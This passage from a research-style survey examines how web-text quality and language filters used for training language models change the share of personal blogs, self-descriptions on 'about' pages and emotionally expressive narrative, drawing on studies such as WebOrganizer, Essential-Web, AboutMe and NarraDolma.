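DCLM-fasttext gives high scores to text that reads like an answer to a question. Forum posts often do, since their writers address someone directly and explain things in everyday words. The Reddit posts among its training examples probably raise the scores of other forum posts too. The filter nearly triples the share of creative writing, perhaps because people often ask chatbots for stories and poems. Both filters reduce the shares of reviews and personal "about" pages, which are often short and full of details about one restaurant or person, and don't resemble a lesson or a chatbot's answer.

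The topic shares changed in a similar way. WebOrganizer's "Social Life" topic, which covers family, friends, relationships and community, made up 4.8% of the corpus before filtering. FineWeb-Edu reduced it to 1.3%, while DCLM-fasttext left it almost unchanged at 4.4%. If topic and format were independent, blogs about social life would make up about 1.1% of the original corpus (22.9% of 4.8%), 0.2% after FineWeb-Edu and 1.1% after DCLM-fasttext. The true shares are probably higher, because people are more likely to write about their families on a blog than in most other formats.

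The format shares also don't show which blogs each filter keeps. Wettig and colleagues tested how much this matters by training one model on pages a filter had chosen and another on pages with the same proportions of topics and formats, picked at random within each topic-format combination. If the filter only changed the proportions, the two models should perform equally well.

Matching FineWeb-Edu's topic and format proportions alone gave 84% of the filter's improvement on a set of nine standard tests. For DCLM-fasttext, the figure was only 35%, so most of that filter's benefit came from choosing particular pages within each topic and format. A corpus filtered with DCLM-fasttext may therefore have plenty of personal blogs, but these are likely to be ones that explain something. A blogger's guide to applying for a mortgage would probably score higher than her account of her divorce. Nobody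 has published a comparison of the blogs that passed the filter with those that failed it.

### Are blogs useful for training?

Wettig and colleagues' other experiments give little evidence that the filters remove blogs because blogs don't help a model learn. They trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of formats, scored each on two tests, and used the results to predict the best mixture for each test.

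For MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, the predicted mixture contained 26.4% personal blogs, more than the original corpus. For HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, it contained 31.5%. Both mixtures had a much smaller share of product pages than the corpus. In the mixture for both tests together, the blog share was only 19.7%, perhaps because tutorials and academic writing took up 37% and left less room for other text. The drop may also be noise, since the researchers acknowledge that their predictions are sensitive to noise.

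Of the nine tests, Social IQa, which covers social situations, is the most likely to benefit from personal writing. A one-billion-parameter model scored 49.9% when trained on unfiltered text, 47.9% on text filtered with FineWeb-Edu, and 50.7% on text filtered with DCLM-fasttext. These scores rank in the same order as the amounts of blog and forum text in the three selections. But a model trained on the format mixture with 31.5% blogs scored 48.7%, which doesn't fit the pattern. The differences are small, and each score comes from a single model.

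### Essential-Web's document types

Essential AI applied WebOrganizer's formats to a much larger corpus, Essential-Web, which has 23.6 billion documents from 101 Common Crawl snapshots collected between 2013 and 2024. Its obscenity filter is milder than C4's, which matters for personal writing. Both use the same word list, but C4 drops a page for a single match, while Essential-Web allows up to ten.

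Every document in Essential-Web has labels in 12 categories, such as subject, reading level and depth of reasoning. Two of the categories describe the type of document. One uses WebOrganizer's 24 formats plus "Unclassified" for pages that fit none of them. The other uses Essential AI's own list, which includes "News / Editorial", "Social / Forum" and "E-Commerce / Marketplace". The closest label on that list to a personal blog is "Personal / Misc", which covers blogs and user profiles but is a poor basis for counting personal text because it also includes miscellaneous pages.

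The labels again come from distillation. Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, labelled 104.6 million documents, and the researchers trained a 500-million-parameter model to imitate it. The smaller model needs no instructions and writes its labels in a compact form of about 51 tokens instead of about 791. These changes made it 50 times faster, but labelling the whole corpus still took 512 graphics processors about a week.

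Unlike WebOrganizer's classifier, Essential-Web's can give a page a second label in each category, so an auditor who counted only first labels might miss some personal blogs.

Essential-Web compared the small model's labels with those of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 2,017 random documents. Average kappa for the WebOrganizer formats was 0.88, slightly higher than the 0.85 for the larger model it learned from. These values are hard to apply to blogs, because one shared label is enough to count as agreement. If GPT-4o labels a page a personal blog and a tutorial, and the small model labels it a tutorial and a listicle, that counts as agreement even though only GPT-4o labeled it a blog. The kappa values also cover all formats together, so they don't show how often the small model misses a blog.

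To check the labels, Essential AI had six people label 1,150 documents, with three people reading each half. They labelled each document's subject, WebOrganizer format, reasoning depth and educational level. The results below are averages over all four categories.

| Pair of annotators | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.38 to 0.54 |
| A person and a language model | 0.48 to 0.74 |
| Two language models (Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3) | 0.81 |

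Each of the six people agreed more with the two language models than with the other five, probably because each person made mistakes that nobody else made. A model that makes fewer mistakes will then agree with each person more often than two people agree with each other. The result supports using language models as annotators, and by extension WebOrganizer's method, although Wettig and colleagues used a different model. It is weaker evidence about blogs in particular, because it is an average, and judging how much reasoning a page contains may be easier or much harder than recognising a blog.

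The main text of *Essential-Web v1.0* gives no share for blogs or comment sections. It focuses on using the labels to extract specialised training sets. Essential AI released the labels with the corpus, so a researcher could count the blogs with a simple database query. That count would cover about a hundred times as much text as WebOrganizer's figures.

The specialised sets show how developers can use format labels to remove personal text deliberately. Essential AI's mathematics filter accepts personal blogs, comment sections and Q&A forums if the content is correct and shows some reasoning, but its medicine filter excludes any page whose first label is personal blog, comment section, user review or personal "about" page. A patient's account of six months of chemotherapy would fail the medicine filter however accurate it was. This makes sense for a developer who wants reliable medical facts,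 but the resulting training data would contain little about what it is like to be ill.

### NVIDIA's earlier count

A year before WebOrganizer, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) sorted Common Crawl by "type of speech" in *Data, Data Everywhere*. They trained a classifier on a small set of labelled pages and applied it to all of the more than 90 crawls available up to August 2023. News articles, blogs and "websites" (the homepages of organisations, products and individuals) made up over 65% of the documents. The researchers found little conversational text.

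The closest WebOrganizer formats are personal blogs, both kinds of news, product pages and both kinds of "about" page, which together make up 49.6% of the tokens. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because NVIDIA's figure is a share of documents and WebOrganizer's is a share of tokens, so short homepages weigh more in NVIDIA's. The "websites" type also groups a teacher's home page with a manufacturer's, the same problem that made Longpre and colleagues' largest category hard to use.

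Parmar and colleagues also labelled the pages by subject and quality, and found that pages about online communities were mostly low quality and among the most likely to be toxic. A developer who filters by quality or toxicity will therefore tend to remove places where people talk to each other. The researchers suggest that the shortage of conversation on the web is one reason models need further training before they can chat well, though they did not test this.

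NVIDIA's developers partly made up for the shortage with a separate collection of conversations, mostly from Reddit, which holds 59 billion tokens, about 5% of the English text in their study. Dolma's developers split Reddit threads into single posts, but NVIDIA's kept the longest chain of replies under each submission and marked who was speaking. They then removed any conversation that an automatic tool rated as at least 50% likely to be toxic. A reader could therefore follow a stranger consoling someone over several turns, which is impossible in Dolma's version, but would find fewer quarrels.

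## About pages: which self-descriptions filters remove

WebOrganizer's labels show how much blog text a quality filter removes, but not who wrote it. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page, then tested which creators lose pages when developers filter text by quality or language.

### From an "about" page to a description of its writer

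The researchers searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for addresses ending in "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio". They skipped pages that a language detector rated as unlikely to be English, and sites with several matching pages, because it would be unclear which one described the creator. From each remaining site they also took one other page at random and ran that page through the filters. For example, if a plumber's "about" page mentions his three children and the random page lists his prices, the researchers test the filters on the price list and record the result as that of a page by a father.

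The researchers labelled a site as an individual's if its page address said "about-me" or "bio", and as an organisation's if it said "about-us". To label sites with plain "about" addresses, they trained a classifier on 10,000 pages of each kind, using pronouns and the number of people named. Its F1 averaged 89%, but the test labels also came from the addresses, so a freelance photographer with an "about-us" page would count as an organisation even there. In total, the researchers labelled 2.6 million sites as individuals' and 7.7 million as organisations'.

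To find the creators' interests, an algorithm grouped the "about" pages by vocabulary into 50 clusters, each named after its most typical words, such as "fashion, women, brand". The algorithm pushes clusters towards equal size, so the share of sites in the "blog, like, love" cluster (1.7%) doesn't measure how common blogging is.

The researchers trained a language model to pick out the social roles people give themselves, as in "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother", and to ignore other roles mentioned on the page. They labelled 1,000 sentences by hand and kept 200 for testing. On those 200, the model had 86% precision and 95% recall. It found at least one role on 78% of individuals' pages. The roles include "baby", from people who describe themselves as an eighties baby.

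Lucy and colleagues used a program that recognises place names to assign each site the country it mentioned most. This gave 63% of sites a country, compared with 10% when using country-specific addresses such as .uk. In a hand check of 200 pages, the program identified a country correctly on 91%, but only 79% of the sites were based in the country they mentioned most. A company, for example, may name the places it ships to more often than its home country. The researchers did not try to infer race or gender, which people seldom state on these pages.

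### The ten filters

Six of the filters judge quality and four judge whether a page is in English.

| Filter | What it checks | Where developers used it |
|---|---|---|
| WikiWebBooks | Resemblance to Wikipedia, pages linked from Reddit, and books | GPT-3 |
| OpenWeb | Resemblance to pages linked from Reddit | The Pile |
| WikiRefs | Resemblance to pages that Wikipedia cites | LLaMA, RedPajama |
| Wiki | Resemblance to Wikipedia | Part of the reference text for GPT-3 and PaLM |
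| Wikipedia perplexity | How predictable the wording is to a model of Wikipedia | CCNet, a tool for cleaning Common Crawl |
| Gopher rules | Length, repetition, symbols and common words | Gopher, RefinedWeb |
| fastText | Probability that the page is in English | LLaMA, RefinedWeb |
| CLD2 | The same | The Pile |
| CLD3 | The same | Multilingual C4 |
| langdetect | The same | C4 |

The first four are simple statistical classifiers. Lucy and colleagues trained each one to tell its reference text from ordinary Common Crawl text, with about 300 million tokens of each. The perplexity filter instead predicts every word from the four before it. For a page of $N$ words $w_1, \ldots, w_N$,

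$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i \mid w_{i-4},\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A low value means that the wording would be unsurprising on Wikipedia.

The Gopher rules don't use a trained model. Among other things, a page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, contain at least two of eight common words such as "the" and "with", and not have too much repeated text. The length rule alone caught 20% of the sampled pages, the repetition rules 13% and the common-word rule 10%.

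Developers have used the scored filters with many different cutoffs, so Lucy and colleagues tried two. One keeps only the 10% of pages with the highest scores, and the other removes only the 10% with the lowest. The average rate in each test is therefore 10%, and a group that keeps 20% of its pages under the strict cutoff keeps them at twice the average rate. These rates allow comparisons between groups, but they don't show how much text the developers of a particular model removed. CLD2 and langdetect gave so many pages the same score that the researchers had to use a single cutoff for both tests. For Gopher, they used the original rules.

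### Individuals and organisations

Lucy and colleagues expected organisations to do better, since they can pay editors. Individuals did better under nearly every filter.

| Filter | Individuals' pages kept (strict cutoff) | Organisations' pages kept (strict cutoff) | Individuals' pages removed (lenient cutoff) | Organisations' pages removed (lenient cutoff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiWebBooks | 15% | 8% | 9% | 10% |
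| OpenWeb | 14% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| WikiRefs | 11% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Wiki | 12% | 9% | 8% | 11% |
| Wikipedia perplexity | 12% | 9% | 8% | 11% |
| fastText | 17% | 8% | 8% | 10% |
| CLD3 | 12% | 11% | 9% | 10% |

CLD2 and langdetect treated individuals' and organisations' pages almost alike, and the Gopher rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. The strict WikiWebBooks cutoff raised individuals' share of the sites from 25% to 37%.

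Much of the gap comes from shops and manufacturers, whose pages tend to be short, repetitive and full of product codes. But in a regression on the WikiWebBooks scores, an individual's page still scored 0.12 standard deviations above an organisation's page with the same topic, region and length. Doubling a page's length raised the score by 0.14. Topic mattered more. News and media pages scored 0.41 above the art cluster used as the baseline, and cleaning and repair pages scored 0.57 below it. Together, these features explained only 12% of the variation in scores.

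Individuals' websites are often also professional. The most frequent roles include artist, director, designer and photographer, each with well over 150,000 mentions, while "mother" has 76,000 and "wife" 53,000. The cluster "blog, like, love" is probably closer to diaries, and the filters treat it differently. Under the strict cutoff, fastText kept 22% of the cluster's pages, a larger share than it kept of any other cluster. Under the lenient cutoff, WikiRefs removed 21%, more than it removed from any other cluster. WikiWebBooks kept 16% under the strict cutoff and removed 16% under the lenient one, so blogs are overrepresented among both its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring pages.

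### Occupations, interests and regions

The next table gives the extremes for each scored filter. Removal rates are for the lenient cutoff and retention rates for the strict one.

| Filter | Interest removed most | Role removed most | Role kept most |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiWebBooks | Home, homes (21%) | Home inspector (33%) | Correspondent (38%) |
| OpenWeb | Estate, real (20%) | Home inspector (31%) | Game developer (43%) |
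| WikiRefs | Blog, like (21%) | Quilter (25%) | Correspondent (32%) |
| Wiki | Service, cleaning (22%) | Wedding planner (21%) | Laureate (35%) |
| Wikipedia perplexity | Fashion, women (24%) | Jewelry designer (17%) | Law clerk (30%) |
| fastText | Fashion, women (21%) | Lighting designer (19%) | Christian (32%) |
| CLD3 | Fashion, women (19%) | Lighting designer (24%) | Counsellor (30%) |

With 780 roles, some will have extreme rates by chance. But each role occurs at least 1,000 times, so if roles made no difference, the highest rate would probably be around 13%. Most of the rates in the table are far above that.

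The reference texts explain many of the preferences. Reddit users link to pages about software, and a filter trained on those links favours game developers. Wikipedia covers opera much more than raising toddlers, and the Wiki filter kept 33% of sopranos' pages under its strict cutoff. It removed 18% to 20% of the pages of people who call themselves "momma", "mama", "mommy" or "mummy", even under its lenient cutoff. fastText, which checks only for English, kept 29% of the "mummy" pages under its strict cutoff, almost three times the average, so parents' pages are evidently written in fluent English but don't resemble an encyclopedia.

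The Gopher rules removed 47% of pages in the fashion cluster, 42% in furniture and jewellery and 40% in online shopping, but only 19% in law and in "blog, like, love". Among roles, jewellery designers lost 42% of their pages and counsellors lost 16%. Lucy and colleagues read some of the pages in the clusters with the highest removal rates and found product names and specifications that had probably accompanied pictures. An illustrator's site may also consist mostly of pictures, with almost no sentences.

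Pages from more prestigious occupations tended to score better on five of the quality filters, but the correlations between prestige ratings and scores were only 0.17 to 0.23. Prestige therefore accounts for at most about 5% of the variation in scores between occupations.

Regional differences were small under the Gopher rules, which removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. They were larger for some language filters, such as CLD2, which was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Manufacturers' sites explain part of this gap, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites fall into a single cluster about equipment, but Asian pages still scored lowest on all four language filters after the researchers controlled for topic. Some of these pages repeat their text in a second language, and the filters also misclassify English sentences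 full of foreign names as another language. The true regional gap is probably wider, because pages that looked least English never entered the dataset. The researchers found no reliable link between page removal and a country's wealth.

### Writers and text outside the sample

Every site in AboutMe contributes one page to the test, whether it is a diary with 3,000 posts or a dentist's site with four pages. The 25% share for individuals is therefore a share of websites with "about" pages, and can't be converted into a share of a corpus's tokens. It is also weak evidence of how much of the text is personal, because an estate agent's own site may consist entirely of listings.

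The search for "about" pages misses people without a website, such as someone who has written about her illness for ten years on Reddit or in the comments under other people's posts. It also misses a blogger who calls the page "my-story".

The design is much stronger for comparing filters. All ten processed the same pages, so differences in their results can't come from the sample. But the researchers tested each filter separately, while developers apply several in a row, and a page that passes one may fail the next.

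### Newer filters

*QuRating* (2024) reports a direct repetition in which the results for interests and occupations broadly hold. The paper describes a model trained on GPT-3.5's judgements to rate text for writing style, facts and trivia, educational value and required expertise. The researchers used each rating to select 10% of the AboutMe pages and calculated how much of each group remained. Nobody appears to have published a test of FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-fasttext on AboutMe.

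The three ratings other than writing style again kept few shop and fashion pages, about 6% to 7%. Selection by required expertise kept 22% of pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of those by people who call themselves "mommy". However, the groups that lost the most pages changed with the definition of quality. WikiRefs kept 30% of bandleaders' pages under its strict cutoff, while selection by educational value kept 7%.

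The rates were slightly more even across groups than those of the older filters, but this depended on the selection method. The developers drew pages at random, giving higher-rated pages better odds. When they took the top 10% instead, the differences between groups grew much larger. FineWeb-Edu applies a fixed cutoff to its scores, so its effects may be closer to the second result. The test covered interests, roles and regions, but didn't compare individuals with organisations.

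The closest evidence for that comparison on the two newest filters is WebOrganizer's format counts, which show that both filters cut product pages more heavily than personal blogs. This fits the AboutMe result, but findings about one filter can't be assumed to hold for the other. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the websites that each filter rated highly in one Common Crawl snapshot and found only 368 in common among the top 1,000.

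Style may affect the newer filters as much as it did the older ones. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information. The pages' average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of them moved from rejection to acceptance at a cutoff of 3. The rewriting may have changed more than style, but scores rose in all 26 subject areas. Rewriting a first-person account of a difficult birth as an encyclopedia entry would presumably raise its score, but the result would no longer be personal text.

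Other studies sort text by dialect or by the people it mentions. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on African American Language, which C4's blocklist had removed at a high rate. Thirteen were more likely to remove it than to remove White Mainstream English. African American Language makes up an estimated 0.03% of documents in FineWeb but 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. The documents in African American Language were about a third shorter on average, which may partly explain why the filters were more likely to remove them. The dialect labels are also weak. Native speakers who read a sample of the C4 documents that the classifier had labelled African American found features of the dialect in fewer than half.

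*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines filters for harmful text. Among Common Crawl sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, the sexual word list used for C4 flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read, though the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed. A transgender woman describing herself on an "about" page may use the same words, but the study doesn't separate self-descriptions from sentences about other people.

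## NarraDolma: narrative and inner emotion in Dolma passages

A format label that identifies a page as a personal blog doesn't show whether the blogger describes any feelings. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored about 13 million three-sentence passages from Dolma on several features of storytelling, including how central somebody's emotions are to the passage. They named the scored collection NarraDolma.

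### Where people tell stories on Reddit

Three of the four researchers had earlier studied the simpler question of whether a Reddit post contains a story. *Where Do People Tell Stories Online?* (Antoniak, Mire and colleagues, 2023) defines a story as a sequence of events involving one or more people. Two events are enough if they are meaningfully related. A student asking for careers advice tells a very short story when she mentions that she left computer science after discovering a subject she preferred. A man who mentions ordering an Xbox and buying an adapter doesn't tell a story, because he doesn't connect the two purchases.

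Two of the researchers marked every story in StorySeeker, a collection of 502 posts and comments. They agreed on whether a text contained a story with a kappa of 0.66. After they settled their disagreements, 64% of the posts and 34% of the comments contained one. The story was often only part of the text. Of the 101 texts kept for testing, 38% contained a story, but only about 27% of all tokens in those texts belonged to one.

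The researchers then trained a classifier and ran it on 1,000 texts from each of 291 subreddits. It detected a story in 98% of the texts from r/tifu, where people describe their own blunders, and in 11% of those from r/Futurology. Forums about addiction, animals and health had high rates of storytelling, while forums about politics, software and religion had low rates.

The classifier found stories in 52% of texts across all the forums, but this is not an estimate for Reddit as a whole, because every text in the sample came with a short summary by its author, which people mostly add to long posts. The classifier also overcounts stories. Its precision was 72% and its recall 86%, so by the ratio used earlier for the Persian registers, the true share in this sample would be nearer 44%. Antoniak and colleagues advise readers to treat the rates as rankings, and they found a similar ranking in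 posts without summaries. Dolma's Reddit text may be more like their sample than like Reddit as a whole, since Dolma's developers also dropped short posts.

They found no significant link between how often a community tells stories and how toxic its language is, so a filter that removes toxic forums won't necessarily remove more stories than other text. *Social Story Frames* (2025) examines why people tell such stories and how readers respond. It reports that forums on unrelated subjects, such as make-up and building computers, can use stories in similar ways.

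### Narrative as a matter of degree

A yes-or-no narrative label fits many texts badly. A novel can spend a page on inheritance law, and a court judgment can recount a quarrel between neighbours in detail. Many narrative theorists therefore treat narrative as a matter of degree.

*NarraDetect* (Piper and Bagga, 2025) introduces a dataset of 13,543 five-sentence passages from 18 genres. Eleven genres are labeled narrative, including fables, memoirs and AskReddit posts, and seven are labeled non-narrative, including legal contracts and Supreme Court decisions. Three literature students also scored 394 passages from 1 to 5 on how prominent the people experiencing events are, how clear the sequence of events is, and how fully a reader can picture the world described. About 6% of these passages had scores that contradicted their genre's label.

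Most of the students' average scores were below 2 or above 4. This is only weak evidence that a yes-or-no label would be enough for web text, because Piper and Bagga chose genres that differ sharply. The web has many texts in between, such as a company's account of how its founders met.

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) used three language models to score the rest of the passages on the same scale. On average, the models' ratings differed from their shared mean by 0.26 points, compared with 0.41 for the students. As with Essential-Web's labels, closer agreement between models doesn't rule out shared mistakes.

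Johnson and colleagues divided the three questions into 11 dimensions and added event density, the number of events per token. The table applies them to an invented passage by the daughter whose father had a stroke:

> Dad called me by a word I'd never heard and dropped his cup. In the ambulance I was so frightened that I forgot our address. By lunchtime he couldn't lift his right hand.

The last column is an illustrative reading of the published scales, not classifier output. The first nine dimensions are scored from 1 to 5.

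| Dimension | What it measures | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Focalization | How far a character's perceptions and inner life shape the telling | 4 |
| Internal emotion | How central a character's emotional states are | 3 |
| Internal cognition | How central a character's thoughts, reasons and wishes are | 2 |
| Change of state | How central a change in a character's condition is | 5 |
| Conflict | How central opposition is, including struggle with circumstances | 2 |
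| Concreteness | How tangible the things described are | 3 |
| Temporal grounding | How firmly the passage is set in a particular time | 3 |
| Spatial grounding | How firmly it is set in a particular place | 2 |
| Sensory detail | How central sights, sounds and other sensations are | 2 |
| Temporal order | Share of neighbouring event pairs with a clear order | 2 of 2 |
| Causal relation | Share of neighbouring event pairs in which one event causes or enables the other | 0 of 2 |
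| Event density | Events per token | 3 in 33 words |

The passage scores 4 for focalization because the reader learns nearly everything as the daughter noticed it. Its emotion score is lower because only one of the three sentences is about her fear, though that fear is explicit. "Couldn't lift" does not count as an event because the scheme excludes things that didn't happen.

A hospital record of the same morning might read "Patient, 71, admitted 3 March 2019 with slurred speech and weakness in the right hand." It records much the same change in the father's condition but would score 1 for both focalization and emotion. Focalization can also be high without emotion, as when a man explains step by step why he preferred one mortgage to another.

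The emotion score roughly measures emotionally expressive text, since it covers the feelings of anyone in the passage. An invented character's grief can score 5, so the score does not measure personal text.

The scale measures how central an emotion is to a passage, not how strong it is. A passage about quiet contentment can score higher than one that briefly mentions terror. Johnson and colleagues also told the language models to score what a passage contains, not what a reader could infer. If a woman records the date of her son's death and what she did that afternoon, without mentioning a feeling or describing a gesture, the emotion score should be 1.

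### From 51 million passages to 13 million

Johnson and colleagues excluded code, mathematics, academic papers, question-and-answer pages and instruction data from version 1.7 of Dolma. From the remaining twelve sources, they took about 51 million passages from 15 million documents.

They then trained a classifier on StorySeeker and NarraDetect to score each passage from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to be narrative. They used this score only to choose passages, drawing three-quarters of the final sample from those that scored above 0.5 and the rest regardless of score. They also balanced the Common Crawl passages across WebOrganizer's topics so that common subjects such as news would not dominate. The final sample contains 13.3 million passages from about 3.7 million documents.

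NarraDolma reports no accuracy figure for its narrative filter on Dolma passages, and the filter seems lenient. Under StorySeeker's definition, a story needs at least two events, but for about 1.5 million of the 3.7 million documents, the researchers' event detector found fewer than two in every sampled passage. Some of those documents will have come from the unfiltered quarter of the sample, and the detector misses some events, but many passages with hardly any plot probably still passed the filter.

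One researcher scored 400 passages by hand, and two other people rescored about 120 of them for agency and setting. Three language models then scored half of the 400 from written instructions. No model was best on every dimension, and the researchers chose Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, because it was cheap and accurate enough.

Gemma then scored 25,000 passages, and the researchers used its labels to train NarraBERT, a pair of small classifiers based on RoBERTa, an older language model with about 125 million parameters. One predicts the nine agency and setting scores. The other predicts whether two neighbouring events have a clear order and whether one caused or enabled the other. The researchers trained the second classifier on a separate set of 61,000 event pairs, because only 35% of passages contain two events to compare.

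### Agreement with human readers

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha at each stage. The averages for Gemma and NarraBERT are calculated from the published scores for each dimension.

| Comparison | Passages | Agency, average | Setting, average | Focalization | Internal emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | About 120 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Gemma and a person | 200 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
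| NarraBERT and a person | 200 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

NarraBERT agrees with the human emotion scores about as well as a second person does. Its average error is 0.43 points on the five-point scale. It is weakest on sensory detail, with an alpha of 0.52, and on the order and causation of events, where its F1 averages 75%, compared with 90% between two people.

These results rest on 200 passages and largely on one person's judgement. The researchers also drew 85% of the hand-scored passages from those that passed the narrative filter. Alpha tends to fall when nearly every passage has the same score, because chance alone would then produce little disagreement. In ordinary web text, where most passages would score 1 for emotion, errors of the same size could therefore give a much lower alpha.

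Errors also tend to raise low scores. The lowest possible score is 1, so NarraBERT can only score a passage with no emotion correctly or too high. A small gap between two kinds of text, such as averages of 1.1 and 1.3, could come from the classifier's errors.

The paper gives two accounts of NarraBERT's training. According to the main text, the researchers trained it on Gemma's labels and kept the human scores for testing. An appendix describes training on the hand-scored passages, in which case the test would not be independent. The documentation for the released classifier, *narrative-likert-roberta*, supports the main text, listing Gemma's labels as the training data and the human scores as held out.

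### Little inner life in most documents

Johnson and colleagues averaged the passage scores within each document before comparing documents. The five agency scores, including emotion, cluster near 1, the lowest possible value, while the setting scores are much more spread out. Dates and place names are common on the web, but few documents present events through someone's perceptions and feelings.

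The researchers deliberately included extra narrative in this sample, so the scores for Dolma's ordinary text are presumably even lower. News partly explains the low scores, since passages from news crawls make up 21% of NarraDolma and a report on a flood can contain many events without describing how anyone felt.

Averaging also hides short emotional passages in longer documents. If three passages from a blog post score 1 for emotion and the fourth scores 5, the post's average is 2. A post with four passages that each score 2 for mentioning faint unease would have the same average.

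Focalization, emotion and cognition have a mean correlation of 0.75, and the most closely correlated pair is focalization and cognition, at 0.82. If 0.75 is the simple average of the three pairs, emotion's correlations with the other two average about 0.72. Squaring that figure shows that emotion shares about half its variation with each of them. A document told from one person's point of view is more likely to be emotional, but its focalization score can't replace an emotion score.

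Some of this correlation may come from how the researchers collected the scores. Gemma gave all nine agency and setting scores for a passage in one response, and NarraBERT predicts them from a single internal representation of the text. If a model represents a passage as intimate overall, all three scores may go up. Johnson and colleagues don't report how closely the scores correlate when people assign them.

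The three inner-life scores have a weak negative correlation with temporal and spatial grounding, averaging −0.23. In one sample passage, for example, a Reddit user writes about violence in childhood and the need to forgive the mother responsible, without mentioning a place or a date. Readers would probably consider it one of the most personal passages in the paper, though it has little of the setting that people expect in a story.

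### Sources, topics and formats

Johnson and colleagues chart the averages for each kind of text and describe the main contrasts in words. Reddit and the Gutenberg books score high on focalization and conflict and lower on temporal grounding. Wikipedia has the opposite pattern. Among topics, social life and literature score high on focalization and history scores low. Crime and law pages score high on conflict but low on focalization, as one would expect of court reports.

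The formats with high focalization are personal blogs, user reviews, comment sections and creative writing. The upper bound for personal text calculated from WebOrganizer's shares included the first three, and NarraBERT's scores give some independent support for treating them as text people write from their own point of view. In creative writing, the point of view usually belongs to an invented character.

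The main text's discussion of formats doesn't cover emotion separately. Emotion rises with focalization, so the same four formats probably score fairly high on it too. Product reviews could easily be an exception, because a buyer can describe a kettle entirely from her own experience without much feeling about it.

The researchers also scored 10,000 documents each in English, Arabic, German and French. The score distributions were similar across languages, though Arabic documents scored higher on spatial grounding. NarraBERT scored machine translations of the non-English texts, so the comparison can't show how well it would work on the originals. Translation may also have weakened or removed some emotional wording.

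### Variation within sources and formats

The average score for a format is a poor predictor of any one page's score. Johnson and colleagues measured how much scores vary within each category, as a fraction of the standard deviation for the whole sample. A value of 1 means that scores vary as much within a category as across the whole sample. The figure was 0.96 for sources, 0.92 for topics and 0.89 for formats.

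These fractions show how much information each kind of label provides. The variance of a score, which is the square of its standard deviation, splits into two parts:

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_c w_c\,\sigma_c^2 + \sum_c w_c\,(\mu_c-\mu)^2$$

Here $w_c$ is the share of documents in category $c$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are that category's mean and standard deviation, and $\mu$ is the mean of the whole sample. The first part is variation within categories and the second is between them. If the typical spread within categories is a fraction $k$ of the total, the labels account for roughly $1-k^2$ of the variance, or about 21% for formats, 15% for topics and 8% for sources. These percentages are approximate because they treat each published average as the spread within every category.

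The spread differs widely between categories, from 0.31 for documentation and 0.68 for Wikipedia to 1.01 for creative writing and 1.09 for Reddit. Documentation varies little partly because its agency scores are already close to the minimum.

Some of the spread within formats may come from labelling errors. Johnson and colleagues gave WebOrganizer's classifier one short passage per document instead of a whole page. Three sentences from the middle of a diary may look like a news report or a novel. Each mislabelled document adds variation to the format it is wrongly assigned to, so correct labels would probably account for more than 21%.

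A developer who wants more emotional text can't reliably get it by adding more Reddit posts or blogs. Johnson and colleagues suggest a mixture heavy on Reddit would contain more inner life but less description and event structure. They recommend selecting passages within each category by their scores. They did not train models on such selections, so it is unknown whether this would change how a model writes about people. They also warn that the released scores could help someone search the corpus for sensitive personal disclosures.

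### Why the scores don't give a share of Dolma

The researchers chose most of the passages in NarraDolma for being narrative, so they acknowledge that their absolute figures do not apply to the full Dolma corpus. For example, if 8% of NarraDolma passages scored 3 or more for emotion, the share in Dolma would be different.

The appendix gives the size of the 51-million-passage pool and the intended proportions of each source, but it doesn't give emotion scores for the pool or the number of passages that passed the narrative filter. NarraBERT scored only the 13 million passages chosen afterwards.

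The published numbers do allow a rough estimate of the distortion. Let $q$ be the share of the pool that passed the filter. A passage that passed was then more likely to enter the sample than one that failed, by a factor of

$$\frac{(0.75+0.25q)/q}{0.25} = 1+\frac{3}{q}$$

About 10 million of the chosen passages had to pass the filter, and the pool held 51 million, so $q$ is at least 0.2. The factor is therefore between 4 and about 16 if we ignore differences between sources and topics.

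Selection on this scale also reduces the differences between formats. Suppose a third of the pool passed, which makes the factor 10, and that 60% of blog passages and 10% of product-page passages are narrative. In the sample, those shares would become about 94% and 53%. The blog share would still be higher, but it would be less than twice the product-page share instead of six times.

People can express feelings without telling a story. "I miss her so much. The evenings are the worst. I don't know what to do with myself" contains no sequence of events, so a filter trained to find stories might reject it. NarraDolma would then include a smaller share of Dolma's passages like this one than of its emotional stories.

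Gutenberg supplies 2.0% of the passages in NarraDolma, about ten times its share of the tokens in Dolma 1.6, and the sample contains no code or academic papers. An estimate for all of Dolma would have to give the books less weight and add back the excluded sources, most of which contain little emotion.

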